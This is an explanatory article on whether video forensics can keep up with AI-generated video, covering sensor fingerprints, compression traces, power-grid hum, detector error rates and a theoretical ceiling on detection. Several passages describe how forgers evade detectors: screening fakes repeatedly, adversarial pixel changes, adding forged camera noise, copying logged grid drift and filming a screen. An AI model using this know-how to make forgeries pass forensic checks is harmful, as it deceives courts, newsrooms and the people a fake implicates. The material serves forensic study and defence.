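# Can digital forensics keep pace with AI-generated video? The evidence from sensor noise, compression, sound and the power grid

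## How a video is recorded, how it is generated, and what an examiner is asked

Digital video forensics is the examination of video files as evidence. Police, courts and news organisations use it when somebody disputes where a recording came from or whether anyone has changed it. Examiners look at the picture, but much of their evidence comes from things a viewer cannot see: the noise of the camera's sensor, the way software compressed the frames, the internal layout of the file, and faint traces of the electricity grid in the sound or the light. The field developed to examine video made with cameras and editing software, but it now also has to deal with generators, AI models that produce video, often with sound, from text, an image or another video. How well examiners can cope depends first on how cameras and generators each produce video.

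### From the scene to the shared file

A phone recording begins when light passes through a small lens onto a sensor, a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. A modern phone sensor measures roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 for a full-size sensor in a professional camera (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021, *Mobile Computational Photography*). The phone's sensor receives so little light that the phone often has to amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Some of this noise varies randomly from frame to frame, but some is fixed because manufacturing leaves each pixel slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours. This fixed pattern is called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) describes it as unique to each sensor and stable over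 time, which is why examiners treat it as a fingerprint.

Most phone sensors also read out row by row, which is called a rolling shutter, so each row of a frame records a slightly different moment. Fast-moving objects look skewed, and lamps that flicker with the mains power can leave faint bands across the picture.

Each photodiode sits under a single red, green or blue filter. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, subtracts the small value that the sensor outputs even in darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and corrects the loss of brightness towards the corners. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the pixels around it. This step, called demosaicing, leaves a regular statistical relation between neighbouring pixels. White balance, noise reduction and sharpening follow, all within milliseconds. These later steps can make the examiner's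 work harder, and Geradts and colleagues count phones' heavy image processing among the main reasons to re-examine the sensor fingerprint, which the field had regarded as a "gold standard" for over a decade. *Source Camera Attribution of Multi-Format Devices* (2019) describes several ways in which cameras resize the sensor image when they record video. A fingerprint taken from a phone's still photographs may therefore not line up with its video frames until the examiner has worked out the scaling.

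Meanwhile, the microphone records voices, the echo of the room and other sounds. Near mains-powered equipment, it can also pick up a hum tied to the electric network frequency (ENF). This frequency is nominally 50 or 60 hertz, and its small drift over time is the same across a whole grid.

One minute of uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second would take up about 11 gigabytes, so the phone compresses it with a codec such as H.264 or HEVC. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes consensus guidance for examiners, describes two ways codecs save space in its *Technical Overview of Digital Video Files* (2026). The codec simplifies areas of similar colour within a frame, and it copies or moves areas that have hardly changed between frames, which can lose small changes. Nobody can recover what the codec discards. Compression also leaves a characteristic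 pattern of blocks, frame types and rounding, and a second round of compression disturbs that pattern in ways an examiner can sometimes measure.

The phone then packs the compressed pictures, the sound and the metadata (dates, device model, perhaps a location) into a container such as MP4. SWGDE says practitioners often confuse the container with the codec, although MP4 files may hold video encoded with different codecs. The container's trace is the order and content of its internal parts, which vary between phones and between editing programs.

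The last step is the upload, when a platform usually decodes the video and compresses it again, which examiners call re-encoding. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) used real uploads to work out the settings of six platforms. WhatsApp's copies had up to 720 lines of resolution in H.264, and TikTok's had up to 1080 lines in HEVC. Re-encoding leaves traces of the platform's settings and partly overwrites the traces left by the phone.

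### From noise to a finished clip

Many current generators use diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to real examples until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. To make something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. Doing this for every pixel of every frame would take too much computation, so most systems work on a latent, a compressed numerical representation. An encoder turns the training videos into latents, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pictures or sound.

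The mathematics fits on one line. Let z be the latent of a training example and ε random noise. At step u the noised latent is

z_u = √ᾱ_u · z + √(1 − ᾱ_u) · ε

where ᾱ_u is a number that falls from near 1, almost all signal, to near 0, almost all noise. The network receives z_u, the step and the prompt, and training minimises the squared difference between its estimate of ε and the noise that the software really added. The survey *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026) sets out this recipe for soundtracks. Of the 29 methods for generating video and audio that it lists, 28 use such audio latents with diffusion or flow, a close relative.

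LTX-2, a model from the company Lightricks that anyone can download, is a good example because its makers published the design. In *LTX-2*, HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026) describe two linked networks, one of 14 billion parameters for the picture and one of 5 billion for the sound. The two exchange information at every layer while they remove noise, so that the sound of an impact coincides with the impact on screen. One decoder then turns the finished video latents into frames. Another turns the audio latents into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A further network, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into a waveform at 24,000 samples a second. Finally, ordinary software compresses the frames and sound with a codec and puts them in a container.

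A generated file is therefore encoded with a real codec and stored in a real container, and its compression traces can look normal. But it was not recorded, so anything in it that resembles the traces of a sensor, microphone, room or power grid is either an imitation the network learned from training footage or a remnant of a real image the user supplied. At present the imitation is often poor. van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026), in *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, note that generative models often neglect the noise profile of real images, and several detection methods exploit this.

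Silence used to be a fair clue that a clip was generated, but it no longer is, because generators now produce sound as well. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented synchronised dialogue and sound effects as headline features. OpenAI withdrew the Sora product in April 2026, but other companies offer the same features. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page advertises "cinematic video with audio", and *OmniVAE* (2026) lists Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, alongside the open models Ovi, LTX-2 and MOVA. On 25 November 2026 another Chinese company, Sand.ai, released MAGI-2, which generates 30 seconds of 1080-line video together with its audio. *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型* (魏 and 鲁, 2026) gives the price as half a yuan per second, or 15 yuan for a full clip, and reports that the company intends to release the model's weights soon.

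### Origin and alteration

People who bring a video to an examiner tend to ask whether it is real, which is too vague to test. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* recommends settling the exact question before any work begins. Most requests are about origin (did a camera record this at the stated place and time?) or alteration (did anyone change the content afterwards?). These questions need different methods. A sensor fingerprint can link a video to one phone without showing whether someone cut ten seconds from the middle. To look for a cut, an examiner can check the compression history, which is evidence against one if it is unbroken but does not identify the phone.

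Neither answer settles whether the events happened as shown. SWGDE points out that a file can come straight from a camera and show a scene that actors rehearsed. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, doesn't help with this either, though lawyers sometimes rely on it. Matching hashes prove that two copies are identical to the last bit, but Geradts and colleagues stress that a match proves nothing about whether the content was authentic to begin with.

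In Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard uses an invented case, set in 2030, to show that a video can have a verified origin and still be false. A forger puts an innocent man's face on the gunman in security footage, plays the result on a screen, and films the screen with a phone that cryptographically signs its recordings. The signature is valid because the phone did record those frames. The examiner uncovers the forgery from a shimmer, which appears where the screen's refresh and the phone's row-by-row readout fall out of step, and from a face that is smoother than the grainy jacket and wall around it.

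Detection means looking for signs that a video is fake, like the smooth face, while authentication means looking for positive evidence that the video is the recording somebody claims it to be. A detector that finds nothing may be weak, so a clean result does not authenticate the video. A missing sensor fingerprint is also weak evidence of forgery, because heavy compression can erase the fingerprint from a real recording. SWGDE therefore lets examiners report that a file is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the result is inconclusive.

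Methods are also either passive or active. Passive methods use only the traces that recording and processing leave unintentionally, while active methods depend on a signature, a watermark or a code in the scene's lighting that somebody added in advance. Forensic examiners mostly become involved after a video has been made, so van Lierop and colleagues consider active methods less widely applicable to forensic work.

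The type of fake matters as much as the type of test. In a fully generated video, every frame comes from a generator. A partly altered video is a real recording in which AI has made one part, such as a face, the lighting or an added ending. Van Lierop and colleagues treat the boundary as a continuous scale, and many cases do fall in between, such as a video generated from a real photograph used as its first frame. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Video*, observe that local manipulation leaves traces in particular places because an authentic recording remains underneath, while full synthesis leaves fewer marks of editing and leads the examiner to rely more on consistency over time, factual plausibility and the file's history. Partly altered videos may be harder for origin tests, because their untouched regions can still hold a genuine fingerprint and their soundtracks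 a genuine hum.

Researchers have been slow to study fully generated video. Van Lierop and colleagues searched work published between January 2022 and June 2025 and found that 98% of the publications on detecting AI-generated media dealt with images and 2% with video. There were many papers on video, but almost all dealt with manipulated footage rather than fully generated video.

### Counting a detector's errors

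Most automatic detectors give each video a score for how suspicious it is, and the user picks a threshold above which a video counts as fake. Suppose an examiner tests a detector on 1,000 real videos and 100 fakes, and 10 of the real videos and 40 of the fakes score above the threshold. The false positive rate, the share of real videos wrongly called fake, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is 40 in 100, or 40%. A lower threshold would catch more fakes but also wrongly flag more real videos.

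AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the threshold. Pairing every fake with every real video gives 100,000 pairs. If the fake has the higher score in 90,000 of them, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

A detector can have a good AUC and still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that matter when a wrong call could discredit a truthful witness. Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on videos put through simulated social-media reposting. D3 had the highest AUC, 0.69, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only about 1% of the fakes, no better than chance. WaveRep had a lower AUC, 0.64, but caught 14% at the same false positive rate.

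How often a flag is correct also depends on the proportion of fakes among the videos tested. If the imaginary detector, with its false positive rate of 1%, checked 100,000 real videos and the same 100 fakes, it would flag about 1,000 real videos and 40 fakes. About 96% of the flagged videos would be real.

### What lands on the examiner's desk

The best material is the original phone with the recording still on it. SWGDE advises examiners to ask whether they can test the device, whether other clips from it exist, who has handled the file, and when and on what equipment the recording was supposedly made. With the phone, an examiner can record new clips in the same mode and compare their sensor noise, compression and file structure with those of the disputed video. The examiner can also check how the phone changes a file when it exports or shares it.

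Examiners often receive only the video file, without the device that recorded it. If the file is an untouched original, they can still examine its structure, compression history and sound. Reference clips from another phone of the same model can help identify the model, but not the individual phone. To identify the individual phone, examiners need other footage recorded on it, perhaps from its owner's archive.

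A copy downloaded from a platform gives an examiner less evidence. In Béchard's story, the downloaded clip has every timestamp reset to midnight, an empty device field and a software tag from a common encoder. This metadata shows only that the file did not come directly from the surveillance system. The examiner's sensible next step is to search for an earlier copy, and one posted two hours before the police download contains part of a signing record.

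Copies that people have reposted many times are worse still. Liu and colleagues re-encoded videos up to 30 times in a row and found that detectors' AUC changed little after the fifth, which suggests that the first few reposts cause most of the loss in performance. Videos in real cases also bring low resolution and bad lighting. A phone recording of a screen can be especially misleading because it carries new, genuine traces of the phone's camera. A general claim that forensics can or cannot expose AI video therefore means little unless it specifies which of these kinds of video the examiner has.

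There are three views on whether forensics can keep up as generators improve. The first is that forensic detection will fall behind, because a generator whose output matches real video in both its low-level statistics and its meaning "leaves nothing to detect", as Liu and colleagues put it. The second is that the physical traces of recording will keep their value, because a forger would have to imitate a particular sensor, room and power grid, and make all three consistent. The third is that cameras, generators or the lighting at an event should mark a video when it is made, so that proof of authenticity no longer depends on unintended traces.

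## The case that generators will outrun forensic detection

The people who expect forensics to fall behind include some who build generators and some who expose fakes for a living. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI and Meta addressed the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the rules of evidence in US federal courts, at a meeting in Boston. The committee was weighing draft Rule 901(c), a special test for evidence that a party calls an AI fabrication. Its chair had said in May that members would leave deepfakes for this meeting (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). OpenAI was pessimistic about whether science will supply a method of telling AI video from real video. It warned that courts may have no reliable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Both companies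 have released video generators and know at first hand how fast the technology improves, but they gave the committee a forecast with no test to support it.

In a survey cited by IBTimes UK, only 15 of 931 judges (about 1.6%) had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. The figure is hard to interpret because it excludes any fakes that nobody disputed.

Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, goes further than OpenAI. After the company launched its Sora app, he told reporters that video had been the "final bastion" because it was fairly hard to fake, and that this bastion "is dying". Tech Digest quoted him alongside Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor whom governments, police and journalists have consulted about suspect media for years. "A year ago, I would have known by looking," Farid said. "I can't do that anymore."

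By June 2026 Farid sounded gloomier. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarises a New York Times profile in which Farid had begun to fail the tests he sets for other people. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. But in the same profile he told a Berkeley class that he was still confident in his abilities, and that his difficulty was time. He said the average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds, and that within 20 minutes "the whole ballgame's basically over".

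Farid therefore supports this view less than the headlines suggest. He doubts his ability to spot fakes by eye, and Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of digital innovation at the CIA, told TIME that spotting deepfakes this way is "becoming nearly impossible". Farid also thinks that forensic answers come too late for the public. Neither point shows that a full examination fails, and a court can wait weeks for one. Showing that even a full examination must eventually fail requires a different kind of argument.

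### A ceiling on every detector

The proof in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) is about text, but it uses no property specific to text, so it applies equally to video.

Let P be the distribution of real video files and Q the distribution of generated ones, so that each assigns a probability to every possible file. Any detector, however it works, divides the possible files into those it flags and those it lets through. Call the flagged set A. The false positive rate is then P(A), the probability that a real file falls in A, and the detection rate is Q(A), the same probability for a fake. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two that any set of files can produce:

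TV = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no file could come from both. Since no detector can beat the maximum,

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between real and AI-generated videos is 0.10. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of real videos can then catch at most 11% of the fakes. More computing power would not raise this limit, which also applies to a human examiner who has only the file.

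The bound on AUC follows from a picture. Plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, inside a square whose sides are 1 long. AUC is the area under the resulting curve. The curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, which puts a triangle in the top left corner out of reach. Its two short sides are each 1 − TV long, so

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

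For TV = 0.10 this gives 0.595, not far above guessing. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

These are ceilings, and a real detector may do much worse. If one fake in ten contains a fault that never occurs in real video and the other nine are perfect, TV is 0.10. An examiner who looks for the fault exposes 10% of the fakes without accusing any real video, and a court could make good use of that. If instead the only difference is that the grain is too smooth in 10% of real videos and 20% of fakes, TV is again 0.10, but a court could make hardly any use of the difference. Flagging every smooth video gives a false positive rate of 10%, and the only way to bring that down to 1% is to flag one smooth video in ten at random, which catches just 2% of the fakes.

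The ceiling also limits how much a viewer can learn from a clean result. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. Given 1,000 real videos and 1,000 fakes, a detector could reach the ceiling for TV = 0.10 by flagging 110 fakes and 10 real videos. Its flags would be right 92% of the time, but 890 of the 1,880 videos it passed would be fakes. Learning that a video had passed would therefore lower the probability that it was fake only from 50% to 47%.

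### How small is the distance?

Nobody knows the true TV for video, because there are far too many possible files to estimate the two distributions directly. Researchers can set a minimum, because every working detector proves that some difference exists. In Liu and colleagues' reposting test, for example, the best AUC was 0.69. By the formula, the real and generated videos there were at least 0.21 apart, sampling error aside, though some of that distance may come from the choice of videos if the real ones showed different subjects from the fakes. Researchers can't set a maximum in the same way, because even if every known detector failed, a better one might still succeed.

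The theorem describes what follows if the distance shrinks, so predicting that detection will fail requires a separate reason to expect the distance to shrink. The usual reason is that training pushes a generator's output towards the distribution of real video, and each new model gets closer. This is plausible for everything a viewer notices, but less clear for sensor noise and other faint traces. Most generators learn from compressed latents that have already lost much of the fine grain, and customers pay for a convincing picture and have no use for realistic sensor noise. A developer or forger who wanted better noise could train for it, though, and nothing in the mathematics rules that out.

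Platforms also shrink the distance. When a platform re-encodes real and generated videos in the same way, TV can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise, because an examiner with the originals could re-encode them and run any test that works on the copies. In practice, re-encoding removes many small differences. A generator's videos may therefore be easy to expose from the original files but very hard to expose from copies on a messaging app.

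The argument takes P to be real video in general, which suits a newsroom with an anonymous clip. In a court case, somebody usually claims that a particular phone made the recording. If the examiner has that phone, P can be the much narrower distribution of files that it produces in the same recording mode. A generator that imitated video in general perfectly would still produce mostly files that the phone could never have made, so TV could be close to 1. The bound would still hold, but it would not limit the examiner much. The forger would have to imitate that one phone, which is harder and requires footage from it.

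### More footage, and why frames are poor witnesses

Within months of the original paper, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) published another reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They pointed out that a detector may have many samples from the same source. If the samples are independent and TV is even slightly above zero, a detector with enough of them can separate the two sources almost perfectly. The number needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many samples.

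Suppose that, in the earlier example of smooth grain, an examiner has 100 independent clips and knows that they are either all real or all generated. About 10 of the clips will be too smooth if they are real, and about 20 if they are generated. If the examiner calls the batch fake whenever at least 18 clips are too smooth, they will flag 1% of real batches and 73% of fake ones. With a single clip, the detection rate was 2% at the same false positive rate.

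This is consistent with the ceiling, which applies to whatever the detector receives. A batch of 100 clips has its own P and Q, which are much further apart than those for one clip. The dispute is about how many independent samples an examiner can expect to have.

The 300 frames in a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second provide less evidence than 300 unrelated images would. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, in the same light and from the same camera. The codec builds most of them by copying blocks from their neighbours, so a smooth patch in one frame often reappears in the next. A diffusion model usually works on the latents for a whole stretch of video together, and if it gets the grain right in one frame, it has probably got it right in the rest.

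Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If the detector's scores for any two frames have correlation ρ, then averaging n frames is worth only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about two. With 0.1 they are worth about ten, and no amount of further footage would bring the figure above ten. Real correlations fade as the scene changes, so the formula is too harsh on long videos. Ten shots in different places should tell an examiner more than one continuous shot of the same total length.

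Chakraborty and colleagues' reply is therefore most useful against an account that posts dozens of generated clips, because an investigator can pool the evidence. It helps less when a lawsuit depends on eight seconds of footage from a doorbell camera. It may hardly help with a partly altered video, because only the altered stretch provides samples of AI output, and averaging over the whole file dilutes them with genuine footage.

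### The arms race

The theorem describes two fixed distributions, but forgers can change theirs. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025), a law review article, centres its warning to judges on this problem and predicts that adversaries will keep adapting their methods to evade detection, in a continuing "cat-and-mouse game".

Forgers have the advantage of moving second, because they can run a fake through public detectors before releasing it and discard any version that gets flagged. Suppose a detector catches 90% of a generator's clips, and each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through. After 20 attempts, a forger has an 88% chance of having at least one clip that passes. At MAGI-2's price of 15 yuan a clip, the 20 attempts cost 300 yuan. The detector's published detection rate would still be 90%, because it describes clips that nobody had screened this way.

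In practice the attempts will not be independent. If the detector responds to a flaw that the generator leaves in every clip, repeating the prompt won't help, but the forger can re-encode the clip, add noise, or switch generators. A forger who has the detector's code can do better by computing which tiny pixel changes lower the suspicion score the most. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid attacked a still-image detector with an AUC of 0.95. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which no viewer could see, cut the AUC to 0.0005, so the detector rated almost every fake as less suspicious than almost every real image. An attack without access to the detector still cut the AUC to 0.22.

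Laboratories can respond by keeping their detectors private, so that forgers can't test fakes against them in advance. But secrecy also makes it harder for the opposing side's expert to check how often a detector is wrong.

Trained detectors also lag behind new generators, because their developers can collect example fakes only from generators that already exist. After a new model comes out, they have to gather its clips, retrain and measure the error rates again, and by then another model may be out. Open weights make the lag worse because a forger can download a generator such as LTX-2 and adjust it on private footage, and the detector's developers may never see any of its output. A Canadian project to build a detection tool for courts has already had similar trouble. Maura Grossman, who co-directs the team, told Loriggio (2026), in *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence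 is 'challenging'*, that the system combines votes from several leading algorithms on whether an item is AI-generated. In the two real situations where Grossman tried it, the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful.

Forgers also have a cost advantage. PYMNTS reports that a student said after Farid's lecture that making deepfakes is "easy, cheap, fast and reliable" while detecting them "is costly and difficult".

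However, a forger cannot revise a fake after releasing it. An examiner preparing for a trial a year later can use detectors that did not exist when the forger ran the checks, and can train them on clips from the suspected generator. The lag therefore hurts newsrooms and platforms, which have minutes or hours to judge a video, much more than it hurts courts. The examiner still needs to know which generator to suspect and to have access to it. OpenAI withdrew Sora about seven months after launching its second version, so anyone now examining a suspected Sora video has to rely on clips saved while the service was running.

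## The case that physical traces of recording will keep their value

An examiner who compares a video with the phone that supposedly recorded it does not need clips from Sora or any other generator. The opposing view starts from tests like this, which compare a video with something real, such as a sensor or a power grid, that stays the same when a company releases a new model.

Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State have made this case since 2022. In *Deterring Deepfake Attacks with an Electrical Network Frequency Fingerprints Approach*, Nagothu, Xu and colleagues (2022) wanted to leave the "endless AI arms race" between detectors and fakes and look for the trace of the mains frequency instead. The most explicit statement came in October 2026 from Southampton Solent University in England. In *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*,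 Wyton and Rehman (2026) accept that trained detectors are losing the race and base authentication on "a signal that generation does not control".

Some practising examiners already work this way. Zeno Geradts, who led the Interpol review of video analysis, investigates cases for the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the Dutch state laboratory. In the NFI's *New NFI and University of Amsterdam methods for recognizing deepfakes* (2022), he described using the power grid to check when someone recorded a video and the sensor fingerprint to check which camera they used. But he also called the work a "cat and mouse game", which is more cautious than saying physical traces will keep their value.

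### What training leaves out

A good enough generator may learn to produce realistic grain. But the prompt does not specify an individual sensor, and the training footage probably included nothing from a particular witness's phone. If so, the model could reproduce that phone's noise pattern only by a coincidence across millions of pixels.

The power grid is harder still to imitate. Its frequency drifts because supply and demand never balance exactly. A video generator could learn what this drift usually looks like and produce a convincing example, but it could match the actual drift between 9:14 and 9:16 on a particular evening only by luck. Yu Chen, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, concedes in Binghamton University's *Professor wins grant to accelerate deepfake detection research* (2026) that a fake can contain a plausible trace, or one copied from an older recording, but argues that neither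 will match the time and place the forger claims.

The argument is stronger for dating a recording than for locating it, because the drift is almost the same across a whole grid. In 2022 the NFI said that its investigators could in theory tell a video made in Paris from one made in Amsterdam, but had not yet validated the method.

Trained detectors mostly look for flaws that generators leave behind, rather than traces of recording. *DeFakePro*, a second paper from 2022, by Nagothu, Xu and colleagues, explains why those flaws may not last. Many generators of the time left unnatural patterns in the fine detail of their frames, but a developer could measure the patterns and train the next model to avoid them. No developer can train a model in advance to match the sensor noise of a phone they have no footage from, or the power grid's fluctuations during a minute that has not happened yet.

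Wyton and Rehman began with the simpler idea that generated video would have no mains flicker, so its absence would expose a fake. They had to give this up because generated clips also contain flicker at the right frequencies. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) shows that small brightness changes that repeat with the frame rate can look just like mains flicker. Their argument therefore applies only to whether the flicker matches a particular stretch of drift in the grid's frequency, and flicker alone does not authenticate a video.

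Better video generators do not defeat these tests by themselves, but better tools for forging traces might, because a forger can generate a video first and then add a camera's fingerprint with other software. In 2022, Nagothu and colleagues cited earlier work in which researchers had inserted camera traces into synthetic images. They chose to use the power grid partly because they thought its random drift would be harder to forge.

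### Evidence from outside the file

The limit set by the total variation distance applies to tests that examine only the file, not to tests that compare it with something else.

Suppose every real recording contained a six-digit number that changed at random each minute, and an independent office kept a list of the numbers. A perfect generator would put a random six-digit number in each fake. An examiner with only the file could only guess whether it was real, since real and fake files would look the same. An examiner who also had the list could check the file's number against the one for the claimed minute. A genuine recording would always match, and a fake would match one time in a million. A forger could improve those odds by reading the list, but not by improving the generator.

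The grid's frequency is a weaker version of this list because it changes slowly and keeps returning to its nominal value. A few seconds of drift can resemble many other moments, though a longer recording is more distinctive. According to Wyton and Rehman, public records of the frequency exist for the United Kingdom and continental Europe, and anyone can make their own by recording the mains. A forger could therefore look up the right minute and add its drift to the soundtrack. Wyton and Rehman explicitly exclude a related attack, in which someone splices in a genuine hum from the right grid and time. Chen's claim that a copied trace will give the forger away therefore holds only if the forger copies the wrong minute.

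Even so, an outside record can settle disputes that have nothing to do with AI. Grant Thornton Austria's *AI Evidence and the role of forensic experts* (2024), a slide deck from the firm's forensic practice, lists a very easy method among the fakes that the firm sees more and more often: people change the date on a device and then create backdated evidence. A video made this way has a real scene, a real sensor fingerprint and a normal file structure, but its date is false and matches the phone's clock. A grid log could reveal the false date, because the phone's owner does not control the log. The NFI gives a similar example, a video from a month ago that somebody claims to have recorded yesterday.

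The University of Maryland's *Electric power grid signatures may aid in image and video verification* describes the same need in news reporting, where location data is often missing or easy to alter. Min Wu, an engineer at the university, has studied the grid signature for more than a decade. The university hopes the signature can help answer questions such as where and when a hostage video was made, and whether its sound was added later.

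Videos can also be checked against records unrelated to the power grid. MacDermott (2025), in a presentation on deepfake crime, recommends checking a video against independent sources, collecting phone records and GPS data, and interviewing other people who appear in it. If the records show that the phone was 30 kilometres away at the time, they undermine the video almost regardless of how good the generator is.

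In a video call, the other participants' recordings can supply the reference, which removes the need for a national archive. With DeFakePro, each participant's device extracts the mains trace from its own recording and sends it to the others. The software derives a shared reference from these traces and compares each stream with it. The method works only if the attacker controls a limited number of the devices and the participants are indoors on the same grid.

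A physical trace is much weaker evidence when the examiner has no outside record to compare it with. The NFI has been developing a way to measure a pulse from the slight colour changes that each heartbeat causes in the face. Computer Weekly's *Dutch researchers use heartbeat detection to unmask deepfakes* reports a worry from a conference where Geradts presented the work that future generators might learn to include a heartbeat. An examiner usually has no record of how fast the person's heart was beating, so any plausible pulse could pass. If the person had worn a smartwatch that stored their heart rate, the forger would have to match that record too.

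### Making every trace agree

Forgers also have to get many things right at once. The US defence research agency DARPA built its SemaFor programme partly around this problem. DARPA's *SemaFor* page argues that a full set of detectors would force forgers to get every detail correct, while defenders would need to find only one inconsistency, or a very few. DARPA was writing about errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. The same page warns that forgers can often fool detectors that rely on statistical fingerprints with limited extra resources. But the argument carries over to physical traces such as sensor noise if those are hard enough to forge.

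Suppose a forger wants to show a man making threats in his kitchen at nine in the evening, supposedly recorded on a neighbour's phone. The noise must match that phone's sensor after the phone's usual scaling, and the compression and file layout must match its recording mode. The hum in the sound must follow the drift in mains frequency that evening, and the kitchen lamp must flicker at twice that frequency. The echo must suit the room, and the phone's records must not place it somewhere else. Fixing one trace can damage another. If the forger adds the noise before compressing the video, compression may degrade it. If they add the noise to an already compressed video, they have to compress the result again, which can leave signs of double compression.

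A forger can solve several of these problems at once by filming a screen with a real phone, as in Béchard's invented case. The fake then has the phone's genuine sensor fingerprint, compression and file structure. If the forger prepares the fake in advance and films the screen at nine that evening, in a room with mains lighting on the same grid, even the hum and flicker may match the log. These traces are therefore not separate obstacles, because a forger who stages a single recording gets all of them. An examiner would have to look for signs of the screen, the sound of the wrong room, or location records that place the phone elsewhere.

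A single contradiction can expose a fake only if genuine recordings almost never contain similar ones. Honest people trim clips, send them through apps that rewrite the file, and forget to correct a device's clock. An examiner who runs more checks will also find more of these innocent discrepancies. Even a real contradiction disproves only the claim that the examiner tested. If the power-grid hum in a video does not match the time a witness gave, the video may be fake, or the witness may have given the wrong time.

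Geradts's own approach puts less weight on any single finding. Computer Weekly reports that examiners at the NFI use several methods together, chosen to suit the quality of the material, and do not rely on any one alone.

### Confirming genuine recordings

The view also changes what examiners try to prove. Wyton and Rehman want to say when a recording "is what it claims to be". Under their rule, a good mains match supports the recording, but a missing trace counts neither for nor against it, because many real videos lack a usable one. Professional sound equipment rejects hum, and an outdoor scene may have no mains lighting.

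Physical traces of recording have a practical advantage when somebody dismisses a real video as AI. It gives the person who recorded the video little help if a detector finds no sign of AI, but a match with their phone or the power grid is positive evidence, and its value doesn't depend on the examiner having seen the latest generator. ronin4n6labs' *New White Paper* (April 2026) concluded that current methods for detecting AI-generated video do not meet the standards for forensic use. That gives examiners a reason to look for an alternative, but it does not show that authentication by physical traces meets those standards.

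Some of the support for authentication comes from companies that sell tools for it. Magnet Forensics' *Tackling deepfakes* urges examiners to focus on authentication rather than detection, and recommends the company's own Magnet Verify for tracing a file to its source. Forensic Magazine's *A Real Evidence Lead or a Deepfake Fraud?* advises examiners to treat a file's source, context, integrity and any tampering as separate questions. The advice is sensible, but the categories come from training by Amped Software, another vendor. Geradts speaks for a public laboratory, but the laboratory helped develop some of the methods it recommends.

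Researchers disagree about how well the approach copes with partly altered videos. Nagothu and colleagues argue that deepfake software disturbs the pixels enough to disrupt the mains trace, and that comparing the trace with a reference can therefore reveal the change. Wyton and Rehman accept that a face swap can leave the original trace in place. If they are right, partly altered videos are a serious weakness of the whole approach, because examiners would still depend on content detectors, which physical traces were supposed to make less important. Wyton and Rehman's own system lets a confident finding of a fake face overrule a good grid match, but that finding has to come from content detectors, which they call the system's "weakest link".

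### What the view depends on

Physical traces are useful in a given case only if the video contains at least one that has survived sharing on apps such as WhatsApp, that the forger could not easily copy, and that the examiner can compare with a reference. The same trace must meet all three conditions, because a fingerprint that survives ten uploads is no use if the forger can add it in a minute.

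Whether the traces survive compression matters least when police have the original phone. In its slides, Grant Thornton Austria advises examiners to analyse source devices and refuse screenshots. That would avoid much of the problem, but newsrooms often have only a downloaded copy. Wyton and Rehman say that re-encoding by platforms weakens the mains trace. But codecs can improve. When Geradts first thought of measuring heartbeats in video in 2012, compression destroyed the changes in skin colour that reveal a pulse. Computer Weekly reports that by 2025, compression preserved enough of them for the method to work on good footage.

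Whether a forger can copy a trace depends on what they can obtain. The grid's drift is impossible to predict but easy to look up afterwards wherever records are public. A sensor's fingerprint isn't publicly listed, but a forger can estimate it much as an examiner would if people post enough good footage from the same phone. Changing the phone company's location records would require access to its systems. Computer Weekly describes states as the most difficult opponents because they have the resources and know the detection methods.

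Forensic tests may be unusable more often because reference data is missing than because someone has forged the traces. Wyton and Rehman report that access to grid records is restricted in the United States and that China does not publish them. Anyone can start recording the mains frequency today, but that recording can't be used to check a video from last year. The phone said to have recorded the video may also be lost, or its owner may refuse to hand it over.

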